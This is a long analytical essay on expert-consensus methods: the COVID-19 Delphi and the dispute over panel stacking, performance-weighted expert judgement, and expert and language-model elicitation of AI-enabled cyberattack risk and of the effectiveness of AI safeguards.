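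An AI safeguards panel's ratings will probably go out of date sooner than a medical panel's. Fitch and colleagues warn that new evidence and techniques can make medical ratings obsolete, but the carotid ratings were still worth testing after 14 years because patients still had the same disease. AI models and the methods used to attack them can change within months, so organisers who want to check a panel's ratings need to plan the test before the panel meets.

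## The 2022 COVID-19 consensus and the charge of panel stacking

Later trials showed that the carotid panel had been right wherever they tested it. Few recommendations about how governments should handle a pandemic will ever be tested this way, so readers of a pandemic Delphi have to judge it by who was on the panel and how the members came to agree. *A multinational Delphi consensus to end the COVID-19 public health threat* (Lazarus, Romero and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) reported that 386 experts from 112 countries and territories agreed on 41 statements about the pandemic and 57 recommendations for ending it as a threat to public health. Less than two years later, 66 other researchers accused the organisers of favouring people who already held one view.

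### How the organisers built the consensus

Four co-chairs chose a core group of 40 people from 25 countries, mainly for their publications and involvement in COVID-19 issues. The chairs already knew 29 of them well and found seven more through recommendations; the other four were presumably the chairs themselves. Core group members then suggested experts from their professional networks, a method called snowball sampling, and one co-chair reviewed the suggestions. For countries without a candidate, the organisers searched a medical database for local COVID-19 researchers.

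Lazarus and colleagues invited 696 people and asked them to take part only if they considered their expertise relevant. Of these, 386 (55 per cent) completed the first round. The researchers estimated the response rate at 82 per cent by assuming that the 226 people who never opened the questionnaire had felt unqualified, but some of them may instead have been busy or disliked the project. About half the panel came from low- or middle-income countries, and 41 per cent worked mainly in public health.

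The core group drafted the statements from literature published up to January 2022. It did not conduct a formal systematic review, because too many studies existed and more kept appearing. Panellists could agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree or disagree with each item, or say that they were not qualified to answer. The core group decided in advance that an item would pass if at least 67 per cent of those who gave an opinion chose "agree" or "somewhat agree".

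| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean agreement with the statements | 89% | 90% | 96% |
| Mean agreement with the recommendations | Not yet drafted | 93% | 98% |
| Share of the 386 who answered | 100% | 85% | 81–82% |

The panellists made 1,409 comments on the statements in the first round alone, and the organisers rewrote items between rounds in response to such comments. Before the last round, 28 members of the core group met online to discuss the difficult points. All 98 items passed. Even the least popular recommendation, to consider economic incentives for vaccination, had 82 per cent agreement. By the time of publication, 184 organisations in 72 countries had endorsed the results. Lazarus and colleagues took this as a sign of the recommendations' global relevance, but they did not report how many organisations had declined to endorse them.

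### Why agreement rose in every round

Lazarus and colleagues listed the rising agreement among the study's strengths. They thought it showed they had successfully refined the items using the panel's feedback, and it made them more confident in the process. However, rewording an item can raise agreement even if no panelist has changed their mind.

Suppose ten panellists believe that a measure cuts infections by 0, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and 40 per cent respectively. Four of them will accept the statement that it cuts infections by at least 20 per cent. If the organisers change this to "at least 10 per cent", seven will accept it, and if they delete the number, nine will. Agreement has risen from 40 to 90 per cent without any panellist changing their opinion.

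In general, let $A_t(w)$ be the share of the panel that would accept wording $w$ in round $t$. The reported rise between the first and third rounds then has two parts:

$$A_3(w_3) - A_1(w_1) = \underbrace{A_1(w_3) - A_1(w_1)}_{\text{new wording}} + \underbrace{A_3(w_3) - A_1(w_3)}_{\text{changed panel}}.$$

The second part includes learning, herding and dissenters dropping out. Nobody knows how large either part was here, because the first-round panel was not asked about the final wording. An organiser could separate the two parts by showing a random subset of the panel the original wording again in the last round.

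Dropouts probably explain little of the rise. To account for all of it, the 70 or so people who had left by the third round would have had to reject more than 40 per cent of the statements in the first round, against 11 per cent for the whole panel. Herding is harder to rule out. The experiments described earlier show that panellists move towards a majority they can see, but the feedback Lazarus and colleagues describe summarised the edits, not the votes. Panellists might still have felt some pressure to accept an item when they saw that the organisers had revised it to meet objections.

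Some of the rewording must have improved the items, since experts may reject a sound claim because it is badly phrased. But some of the final items are hard for anyone to reject. For instance, 98 per cent agreed that governments should immediately drop measures that are "no longer scientifically valid". A supporter and an opponent of mask rules could both agree with this, because it doesn't name any measures. Other items were more definite, such as the one on which 96 per cent agreed that wide use of high-filtration masks is important for reducing transmission, though it did not specify by how much.

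### The evidence of stacking

In *Panel stacking is a threat to consensus statement validity*, a commentary in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*, Kepp, Aavitsland and colleagues (2024) used this Delphi as their main example. They define stacking as the guided recruitment of people with similar views. It can happen when chairs or core members nominate people with strong views or allegiances that don't depend on the evidence. They argue that the problem gets worse when the same people also choose the topics, word the questions or don't declare their commitments. Stacking can be unintentional, because people who recruit through their own networks tend to find others who think like them.

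Kepp and colleagues measured prior commitments by checking the 367 panellists who had agreed to be named against 11 public lists of signatories, authors and members. They classed all 11 lists as advocacy for "Zero-COVID", the policy of eliminating the virus from a region instead of limiting its spread. At least 14 of the 40 core members (35 per cent) and at least 59 other panellists were on one or more of the lists, making up 20 per cent of the named panel. Only two of these 73 had disclosed this advocacy in the consensus article.

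The core group's share was about twice that of the other named panellists, which fits the idea that the chairs drew on a like-minded network. Kepp and colleagues call that share "extreme" because they estimate that key members of such groups were probably less than 1 per cent of the 720,801 scientists who wrote about COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. But that figure includes everyone who co-wrote a paper on any aspect of the disease. A fairer comparison would be with experts on pandemic policy, and nobody has counted how many of them had signed such letters. A random draw of 40 would include 14 or more signatories about one time in ten if a quarter of those experts had signed, but almost never if only a tenth had.

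The advocates' votes cannot explain the result. Suppose that a bloc makes up a share $b$ of the voters and always agrees. If overall agreement is $a$, agreement among everyone else is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b}.$$

Even if all 73 advocates voted for the least popular recommendation, 76 per cent of the other voters must have agreed with it too, which is above the 67 per cent threshold. For agreement among the others to fall below that threshold, advocates would have had to make up 45 per cent of the voters on that item and 88 per cent on an average statement. Kepp and colleagues think there were probably far more advocates than they found, because most such groups don't publish membership lists, but a bloc that large seems unlikely.

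If prior commitments affected the outcome, they probably did so through the choice of the other panellists and of the questions. Kepp and colleagues point out that none of the 98 items contains the words "lockdown", "learning loss", "cost-benefit" or "tradeoff". They also found that none of the named panellists ranked among the most-cited 2 per cent of scientists in any field of economics, psychology or social science, though the panel may still have included less-cited economists. The panel gave some weight to the costs of restrictions, recommending that governments consider broad limits on civil liberties only if a dangerous variant spread while immunity was waning or vaccines were failing. Still, a panel can agree almost unanimously on 98 items because its organisers left out the questions that would have divided it.

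### Can an expert have no opinion?

An angry reply to Kepp and colleagues on the medical blog Science-Based Medicine objected that the Zero-COVID label was too broad. The list that matched the most panellists, 41, came from a January 2022 letter in *The BMJ* calling for fairer access to vaccines and for "vaccines-plus", which combines vaccination with other measures such as good masks and better ventilation. A person can support all of this without believing that the virus could be eliminated. Without that letter, the count of 73 could fall to as few as 36, the number of panellists on the next-longest list. None of the panel's 57 recommendations calls for elimination.

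But the panel recommended that all countries adopt a vaccines-plus approach, its third-highest priority. At least 41 members had therefore signed public calls for this policy by about the time the panel began to consider it. Their agreement in the final round adds little to what their signatures had already shown.

Science-Based Medicine also accused the critics of having commitments of their own. In the published commentary, five of the 66 authors disclose that they had signed the Great Barrington Declaration, an open letter of October 2020 that opposed lockdowns and proposed letting the virus spread among people at low risk while protecting the vulnerable. John Ioannidis, the senior author, had publicly criticised lockdowns since early 2020 but refused to sign because he objects to settling scientific questions by petition. Counting signatures, as he and Kepp did for the panel, would therefore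 have missed him, which shows that it is a crude measure of opinion. Anyone can check the critics' count by comparing the names with the lists, so their views matter more for their choice of lists and their judgement that 35 per cent is extreme.

The best general defence of the panel is that people who study a subject for two years form opinions about it, and during a pandemic many will express them in public. Excluding everyone who had done so would remove some of the people who knew the most. Kepp and colleagues cite the Guidelines International Network, an association of organisations that write medical guidelines, which discourages including people with strong prior views. But opinions based on evidence are part of what organisers are trying to collect. The problem arises when recruitment makes one opinion much more common on the panel than among equally qualified people outside it.

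Kepp and colleagues want organisers to commission a systematic review, declare all relevant commitments, and take explicit steps to avoid stacking and describe them. They want journals to reject statements from panels that appear substantially stacked. For complicated subjects, they also suggest including experts with different views and people such as families and teachers. These proposals don't specify how many seats each view should get. If organisers give every view equal space, they may exaggerate support for a fringe position, and to match the spread of views in the profession, they would need to survey it.

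To support their case for systematic reviews, Kepp and colleagues write that consensus methods are three to five times as likely to give misleading advice without a systematic review. This overstates their source, a study of guidelines by Yao and colleagues that did not test whether any of the advice was wrong.

### When does consensus count as evidence?

In *When Is Consensus Knowledge Based?* (2013), the philosopher Boaz Miller argued that we should trust a consensus among experts when shared knowledge best explains it. The main rival explanations are a shared bias or a shared interest. Miller proposed three conditions under which knowledge is likely to be the better explanation.

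The first condition, social calibration, requires that the people who agree use the same standards of evidence and mean the same things by their words. The COVID-19 organisers helped by showing panellists the same definition of "ending COVID-19 as a public health threat" in every round. They did less to establish a common standard of evidence, and 97 per cent of the panel agreed that drawing on the research methods of several disciplines had more potential than relying on a single one such as evidence-based medicine. The panel may well be right about that, but a virologist and an engineer could then have agreed with the same item for reasons that the other would not have accepted.

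The second condition is that the consensus appears to rest on several independent kinds of evidence that agree. Readers have to judge this item by item. Nearly every panellist agreed that the virus is airborne and spreads most easily in poorly ventilated rooms, a conclusion that researchers from several disciplines had helped to establish. But the top-ranked recommendation, that preparation for pandemics should involve the whole of society, is mostly a judgement about how governments should organise themselves, and it is hard to say what evidence would count against it. Without a systematic review, readers cannot easily tell which items rest on several kinds of evidence and which are mostly judgements.

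Miller's last condition is social diversity, because people with different backgrounds and interests are less likely to share a bias. The panel did well by the usual measures, with members from 112 countries and territories. But diversity rules out a bias only if the members differ in whatever might cause it. Spinal surgeons from 112 countries could still share a bias that comes from being surgeons, and medical panels show that a shared specialty can matter a great deal. For the COVID-19 panel, the relevant difference was in members' opinions about restrictions and other control measures, which the organisers did not report.

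In *Making Medical Knowledge* (2015), Miriam Solomon criticised a different kind of medical consensus, the conferences that the US National Institutes of Health began holding in 1977 to resolve disputes about medical technologies. According to *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, specialists presented the evidence to a balanced and neutral panel, which then wrote recommendations. This is close to the format Kepp and colleagues would like. Solomon found that the conferences usually took place after the specialists had already agreed, so they did little to settle disputes and mostly publicised an existing view with the authority of a formal procedure.

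Her criticism fits the COVID-19 Delphi quite well, since mean agreement was 89 per cent before the panel received any feedback. The later rounds improved the wording and added recommendations, but there was little disagreement to resolve. Publicising what experts already think can be useful, especially if governments are ignoring it. But the panel's agreement shouldn't count as new evidence on top of the opinions the experts held before they joined.

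### What disclosure would reveal

*ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, published by Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues in 2024, provides a checklist of 35 things that any report of a medical consensus exercise should contain. They developed it through a Delphi in which 72 people agreed to take part and 51 completed the third round. The steering committee stayed off the panel to reduce bias, but it made the final decisions about the checklist. In the COVID-19 consensus, by contrast, the core group wrote the items and was also part of the panel.

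Under the checklist, authors should describe who directed the exercise, who selected the panellists and by what criteria, and how they gathered the existing evidence. They should also declare the conflicts of interest, including non-financial ones, of both the panellists and the people in charge, and say how they managed those conflicts. The checklist covers only reporting, so a stacked panel could comply with every item. Gattrell and colleagues say that it gives no guidance on study design, and its companion document adds that it is not a tool for assessing quality.

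Earlier guidance contained little about the people who run consensus studies. *Existing guidance on reporting of consensus methodology* (van Zuuren, Logullo and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 18 publications on how to report such studies. Sixteen covered panel composition and 13 covered the definition of consensus. Four covered conflicts of interest or funding, only one covered measures to stop conflicts from influencing the result, and none covered the role of the steering committee or chair. Published consensus statements have similar gaps. *Consensus methods in patellofemoral pain*, a review of 22 statements on a common kind of knee pain, found that only four clearly reported the panellists' conflicts of interest. Fourteen had neither a conflict statement nor a funding disclosure.

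Lazarus and colleagues reported more than many organisers do. They said who had chosen the core group, how many of its members the chairs knew well and who had reviewed the nominations. Readers could tell from this that personal networks had shaped the panel, but not which opinions this favoured. *Nature* required authors to disclose unpaid membership of an advocacy organisation, and most of the members whom Kepp and colleagues identified had not done so. But signing an open letter is not membership, so many of the 73 may have had nothing to declare under that rule. Kepp and colleagues could find these people only because their names were already public, and they admit that searching for undeclared conflicts can take detective work.

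Even with full disclosure, knowing that 20 per cent of a panel had campaigned for a policy is useful only if readers also know roughly how common that position is among other qualified people. Organisers could provide this comparison by asking every invited expert one or two questions about the main dispute before the first round, then publishing the answers of those who joined and those who declined. They could also report the final results separately for each side. For a panel on AI safeguards, the question might be whether governments should require companies to obtain a licence before training the most powerful models. If supporters and opponents of licensing gave the same estimate of how many attacks a safeguard would stop, readers could be fairly sure that views on licensing had not determined the answer.

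## Weighting experts by test questions, and a Delphi on AI-assisted cyberattacks

Disclosure can reveal what panellists believed before they joined, but not whose judgement to trust. In the late 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed testing experts to find out. In his method, the classical model, experts answer both the organisers' real questions and test questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers to the test questions, or soon will, and give more weight to the experts who do well on them.

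### How the classical model scores an expert

For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, then over many questions 5% of the true answers will fall below the first number, 45% between the first and second, 45% between the second and third, and 5% above the third.

The calibration score, which Cooke calls statistical accuracy, measures how well an expert's record fits this pattern. Let $p_i$ be the four expected shares and $s_i$ the shares the expert actually got on $N$ test questions. The misfit is

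$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i},$$

where an empty category adds nothing. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a misfit at least this large through bad luck, which one can read off a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 0 means that bad luck is not a plausible excuse.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so the information score rewards narrow ones. It measures how much more concentrated the expert's distribution is than an even spread over a scale that covers all the experts' answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the organisers normally choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel the best score.

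Suppose three experts answer ten test questions. For simplicity, suppose each expert's ranges sit in the middle of the scale and cover the same share $w$ of it on every question. Each expert's information score is then $0.9\ln(0.9/w) + 0.1\ln(0.1/(1-w))$.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers below the range, in its lower part, in its upper part, above it | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 5, 0 |
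| Share of the scale that the range covers | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 | 0.55 |
| Information score | 0.55 | 1.76 | 0.04 |
| Product | 0.46 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Weight, with a cutoff that excludes only B | 96% | 0% | 4% |

Expert B sounds the most precise, but B's ranges missed six answers out of ten when they should have missed about one. Expert C's ranges missed none, but they were so wide that they were almost uninformative. The classical model's combined answer is therefore nearly the same as A's. If A puts the chance that some safeguard stops most attacks at 20 per cent, B at 95 and C at 50, equal weights give 55 per cent and the classical model gives 21.

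Ten questions are not many for such a drastic decision. If one more true answer had fallen below A's range, A's calibration score would have dropped from 0.83 to 0.31.

### Evidence from past panels

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 test questions. When they scored the panels on the questions used to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. This comparison favors performance weights because they were fitted to the answers to those questions.

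A fairer check is to set the weights using some of the test questions and score the panel on the rest. Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80 per cent of the questions, repeated this for every such split, and averaged the results. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the database to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42 of the 49. If the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in ten million tries.

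Performance weights did better because they gave narrower ranges, not because they improved calibration. On the questions held back, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated expert would average 0.5. In the 33 earlier studies, performance weights about doubled the information score, which roughly means the ranges were half as wide. Both articles conclude that this was worth the modest loss of calibration.

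That verdict depends partly on the scoring method. A study with ten test questions leaves only two for checking, which is hardly enough to show that a panel is overconfident. Colson and Cooke answer that this affects both methods equally. But the score multiplies calibration by information, so when the calibration test is weak, the penalty for overconfidence shrinks while the reward for narrow ranges stays the same.

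A measure that does not reward narrowness also favours performance weights, though. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis of older studies by Eggstaff and others, who found that the performance-weighted median was closer to the truth than the equally weighted one in 74 per cent of 75 million held-out predictions. (The enormous number comes from dividing 62 studies' questions in every possible way, so the predictions are far from independent.)

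Critics have found less support for performance weights. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen removed one test question at a time from 14 studies and predicted its answer with weights based on the remaining questions. Performance weights did better in nine of the studies, which could easily be due to chance. Lin and Cheng used the same approach and found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

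Cooke replies that removing one question at a time is biased against his method. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80 per cent chance of landing heads, another gives it 20 per cent, and the coin lands heads five times in ten. The two experts deserve equal weight. But if one tail is removed, the expert who favoured heads looks four times as credible as the other, so the panel gives the missing tail a probability of only 32 per cent instead of 50. Removing a head lowers the panel's probability for that head in the same way. The objection is sound, but Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both articles that defend it, so a test by people with no stake in it would be more convincing.

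Better evidence that experts really differ comes from shuffling their answers. Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each question's answers among the panel members, creating 1,000 scrambled panels per study. If differences in score were just noise, two or three of the 49 real panels should have had an average calibration score above 95 per cent of their scrambled versions, but 20 did. Some people are consistently better than others at stating how much they know, at least within one session. But about three-quarters of the 530 experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5 per cent level.

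Organisers who want only a single best estimate can make it much more accurate without test questions. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but averaging their whole probability distributions and taking the median of the result gave a number quite close to 200, with or without performance weights.

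Across 570 such questions, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.46 times as large as pooling their distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Going from 1.65 to 1 is a 39 per cent reduction in error, not the 65 per cent that Cooke and colleagues report. Pooling with equal weights reduces the error by 32 per cent, and performance weights cut the remaining error by about 12 per cent. Those weights appear to come from the same questions, so the gain on new questions would probably be smaller.

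Nearly all this evidence concerns test questions, because the correct answers to the real questions in such studies seldom become known. An expert who knows how many companies reported ransomware attacks last year may have no special insight into whether a new safeguard will stop them. Organisers must find test questions that require the same knowledge as the real ones, and Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on a good set can take longer than producing the questions. They also discourage mailing questionnaires to many experts when the aim is to measure uncertainty, although most large surveys on AI work this way.

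### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts first study the question and answer it alone. They then see one another's answers and reasons and discuss them with a facilitator, to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate. The organisers combine these second estimates mathematically, so the experts don't have to agree. IDEA is a modified Delphi, with less anonymity than the classical version and no consensus threshold.

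The expert makes each estimate in four steps, giving the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50 and 100 per cent that the truth lies between the two extremes. An expert might say that a safeguard stops at least 10 per cent of attacks, at most 60 per cent and most likely 30 per cent, with 70 per cent confidence. The format is meant to reduce overconfidence. People asked for a 90 per cent range tend to make it too narrow, so this format lets them choose a range first and then say how sure of it they are. It relies on experts judging that confidence well, and researchers can check this only by asking them questions with known answers.

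### A pilot in which two groups disagreed

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) used IDEA to estimate cybercrime risk from an AI model's test results. The team, mostly from the risk-management organisation SaferAI, took five tasks from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. For each task, cybersecurity experts imagined a model that could reliably solve that puzzle but none harder. They then estimated the probability that a criminal group using the model would succeed in creating malware for an attack on a large company. The experts knew that forecasters in another study had put the probability without AI at 25 per cent.

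The experts worked in two separate groups. The organisers split up colleagues from the same organisation and put people from the public and private sectors in both groups. After they removed two people who had misunderstood the question, seven experts remained for the first two tasks and five for the rest. The final estimates were as follows.

| Hardest puzzle the AI can solve, by the time the fastest human team took | Group A | Group B |
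|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28%, 29%, 28%, 28% | 25.5%, 30%, 25.5% |
| 42 minutes | 45%, 41%, 35%, 45% | 27%, 28%, 28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 40%, 32%, 45% | 30%, 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70%, 70%, 75% | 38%, 38% |

On the hardest puzzle, members of the same group gave estimates within five percentage points of each other, but the groups were more than 30 points apart. A panel of only group A would have agreed almost unanimously that such a model nearly triples the criminals' chances, while a panel of only group B would have agreed just as closely that it increases them modestly.

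The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that making working malware is messier than solving neat, isolated puzzles, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. One member of group B wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from how hard a puzzle was to whether it resembled a real network. This is evidence that discussion can increase disagreement between panels even as it brings members of each panel closer to agreement, though with five people, the groups may have differed from the start.

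Discussion also served its purpose in IDEA. On the easiest puzzle, one expert in group B lowered their estimate from 75 to 30 per cent, possibly after realising what the question meant. But the experts had only 15 minutes per puzzle, and some felt they should raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty.

### Nine experts and a ransomware attack

In December 2025 the same organisation published a much larger exercise. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they estimated the yearly economic damage as

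$$R = N \times F \times P \times D,$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $P$ the probability that an attempt succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. They broke $P$ down into steps, such as getting into a network and gaining administrator rights, and multiplied the probabilities of each step given the ones before it.

They first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers no real help, using incident data and a review by one cybersecurity expert per model. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task from either Cybench or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. This lets anyone look up the estimated risk from a new AI model by checking which tasks it solves.

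Human experts did this for only one scenario, in which a skilled criminal group attacks a small company with ransomware. The organisers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI ability, so each expert was asked for 50 estimates, each with a range and a written reason. The experts gave estimates in two rounds. Between the rounds, superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate predictions, led an online workshop.

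The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. One expert gave a figure a third as large as the no-AI baseline, apparently without noticing the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

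The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average, as they might if they took their colleagues' disagreement seriously. The correlation ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with a mean of 0.38. The experts therefore expressed uncertainty in very different ways, but the correlation does not show who was best calibrated, because an expert who was justifiably confident and alone in being right would score low.

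Neither this article nor its companion reports using test questions to weight the experts. The companion, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), mentions simple calibration exercises, but only as training. When combining the answers, the researchers drew on every expert equally often, so a badly calibrated expert counted as much as a well-calibrated one. They did pool whole distributions instead of averaging best guesses, which Cooke's data suggest is the larger part of the gain.

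The team did test one of the experts who reviewed the no-AI baselines. They falsified three of twelve probabilities, rewrote the reasons to match, and warned the reviewer that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three. For example, the team had estimated a 50 per cent chance that attackers manage to run their code. The reviewer was shown 85 per cent and suggested 60. This shows that the reviewer was paying attention and roughly shared the team's views, but nobody knew whether the original 50 per cent was right.

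### How errors multiply

Breaking a risk into parts has advantages. Experts may find it easier to judge whether criminals can get past a company's antivirus software than to judge the total damage from ransomware. Estimating each part separately also shows where experts disagree and which step of an attack is the bottleneck, and researchers can test some of the parts on their own. The methodology article also lists drawbacks. A fixed list of steps leaves out routes that an expert would have allowed for in an overall judgement, and experts may imagine different attacks when they estimate the same step, in which case the combined figure doesn't describe any single attack.

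Whether the total becomes more accurate depends on how the errors are related. When factors multiply, their logarithms add. If each of $k$ factors has a typical error of $s$ on the logarithmic scale, and the errors have an average correlation of $r$, the typical error of the total is

$$s\sqrt{k\,[1+(k-1)r]}.$$

Suppose an expert estimates ten factors and is typically off by a factor of 1.3 on each. If the errors are independent, many cancel out, and the product is typically off by a factor of 2.3. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it is typically off by a factor of 4.9. If they all go in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 14. An expert who could guess the product directly to within a factor of five would do much better by estimating the factors separately in the first case, about the same in the second, and much worse in the third.

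Correlated errors seem likely here because one belief affects almost every answer. An expert who thinks that benchmark tasks are a good guide to real attacks will give higher estimates for the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. In the pilot, group A's average on the hardest puzzle was 1.9 times group B's. If two experts differed by that much, in the same direction, on all four main factors, their estimates of total damage would differ by a factor of 13.

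The researchers partly allow for this. In each run of the simulation, they pick one expert and draw every factor from that expert's answers, so a consistently pessimistic expert's estimates are combined with each other rather than with other experts' estimates. The results therefore show how far apart the experts' totals are, but not any error that all nine experts share. The method also leaves out some links between the factors. More criminals would presumably attempt an attack that had become easier, but the simulation does not tie the number of attackers to the chance of success.

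Multiplication also gives great influence to whoever expects the worst. If eight experts think AI will double the damage and a ninth thinks it will multiply the damage by 50, the average is more than sevenfold, which is far from all nine estimates. In the ransomware scenario, the average of the simulated results was likewise above the middle half of them. A report that gives only the average would hide how much it depends on a few extreme estimates. Dropping those estimates would also be wrong, because rare disasters can account for much of the expected damage.

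Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their estimates also don't yet account for AI companies' own safeguards, because they assume that attackers have full use of the AI. They suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. If ransomware would cause $100 million of damage without AI and $300 million with unrestricted AI, a safeguard that stopped half of the attackers from using the AI would, on the simplest assumptions, reduce the damage to $200 million. Testers could at least partly check a panel's estimate of this factor by attacking protected models.

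### Panels made of language models

Nine scenarios required thousands of estimates, far more than the human experts could supply. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, and gave it five descriptions of a cybersecurity expert to imitate. One human expert then looked through its estimates for implausible values.

Only the ransomware scenario allows a comparison. The model's probabilities there were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away, but its quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. If the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were all 70 per cent lower, their product would be 97 per cent lower. Although the model agreed closely with the human experts on most parts of the calculation, their estimates of the increase in total risk were much higher than its own,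 in places by more than a factor of ten.

The simulated experts agreed with each other more than the human experts did and gave narrower ranges, especially for very capable AI, where the human experts became less certain. The model's estimate of the risk sometimes fell when the hypothetical AI became able to solve a harder task, even though the instructions specified that it could still do all the easier ones.

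These habits produced at least one odd result. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the calculations implied that the best AI of October 2025 had made attacks less damaging. Murray and colleagues give two reasons. One is the model's argument that AI tools would cause friction and mislead skilled attackers. The other is unrelated to cybercrime. The model's ranges were narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which removed the small chance of very high values and so lowered the average.

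The instructions may have contributed to the first. The prompt printed in the methodology article includes the instruction to "account for real-world friction" and a statement that AI errors make failure more likely. This is sensible advice, but every simulated expert received it. A human panel given a single slanted briefing would have the same problem, but its members would also bring experience from outside the briefing.

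Five personas of one model share the same training and instructions, and presumably make many of the same mistakes. Nobody has reported how strongly their errors correlate. If the correlation were 0.8, five personas would be worth 1.2 independent experts under the formula for effective panel size, and a thousand would be worth 1.25. Extra opinions seem to have added little in the study, since a second round with the group's answers did not noticeably improve the estimates.

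In earlier tests, the simulated experts' estimates and reasons closely matched those of only one of two human groups. Murray and colleagues describe the simulated experts as consistent with the more conservative humans. A panel of only simulated experts would probably have missed the pilot's main disagreement, which was over whether solving puzzles means much in practice.

The methodology article also reports that the model's estimates based on two different benchmarks differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. This shows that the estimates are reproducible but doesn't show whether they are accurate.

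Questioning language models repeatedly would be more useful for testing their accuracy. A human expert tires after a few dozen questions, but a model can answer thousands, enough to measure its calibration much more precisely than ten questions allow. Organisers could also estimate how correlated the errors of models from different companies are, instead of guessing. The questions would need answers that appeared only after the models' training, such as the results of new trials that compare attackers with and without AI. Murray and colleagues hope to register predictions for trials of this kind in advance. If human experts answered the same questions, organisers could use the results to weight both the experts and the models.

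## Seventy-six experts rate 27 AI safeguards

In the ransomware model, attackers had unrestricted use of AI, so the model left out the safeguards meant to stop them. A year earlier, in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) had asked 76 experts whether 27 safeguards would work. The safeguards were measures that companies could take when developing the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind the best-known chatbots.

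This was a single-round survey, not a Delphi study. The experts didn't see the group's answers before giving their own, so feedback cannot explain their agreement, though what they had read and discussed beforehand still could.

### The ratings

The survey covered four risks named in the European Union's AI Act: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (called weapons risks below). The experts rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce each risk, which made 108 ratings per person. They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible". They then chose the ten measures they thought would work best together and wrote about 120 pages of comments.

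The table gives the share of experts who strongly or somewhat agreed. The first three measures scored highest overall, and the last three are technical safeguards that researchers have since tested.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | Weapons risks | Bias | Among the best ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 91% | 72% | 91% | 70% | 55% |
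| Risk assessment before release | 82% | 70% | 86% | 78% | 53% |
| Third-party audit before release | 79% | 62% | 87% | 79% | 64% |
| Filtering of users' requests and the model's answers | 68% | 51% | 84% | 66% | 42% |
| Data curation (selecting and cleaning the training data) | 51% | 41% | 71% | 66% | 33% |
| Unlearning (removing knowledge from a trained model) | 37% | 16% | 50% | 26% | 9% |

Agreement ranged from 16 to 91 per cent, and the same measure could score well against one risk and badly against another. The last column is a harder test because each expert could list only ten of the 27 measures. Someone choosing at random would include each measure 37 per cent of the time. Experts listed audits far more often than that, but filtering only slightly more often, despite its 84 per cent agreement for weapons risks.

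"Agree" also covers a range of opinion. Of the 87 per cent who agreed that audits would reduce weapons risks, half agreed only somewhat. As with the invented item about hospitals, an expert who expects a small but certain benefit can agree as strongly as one who expects a large one.

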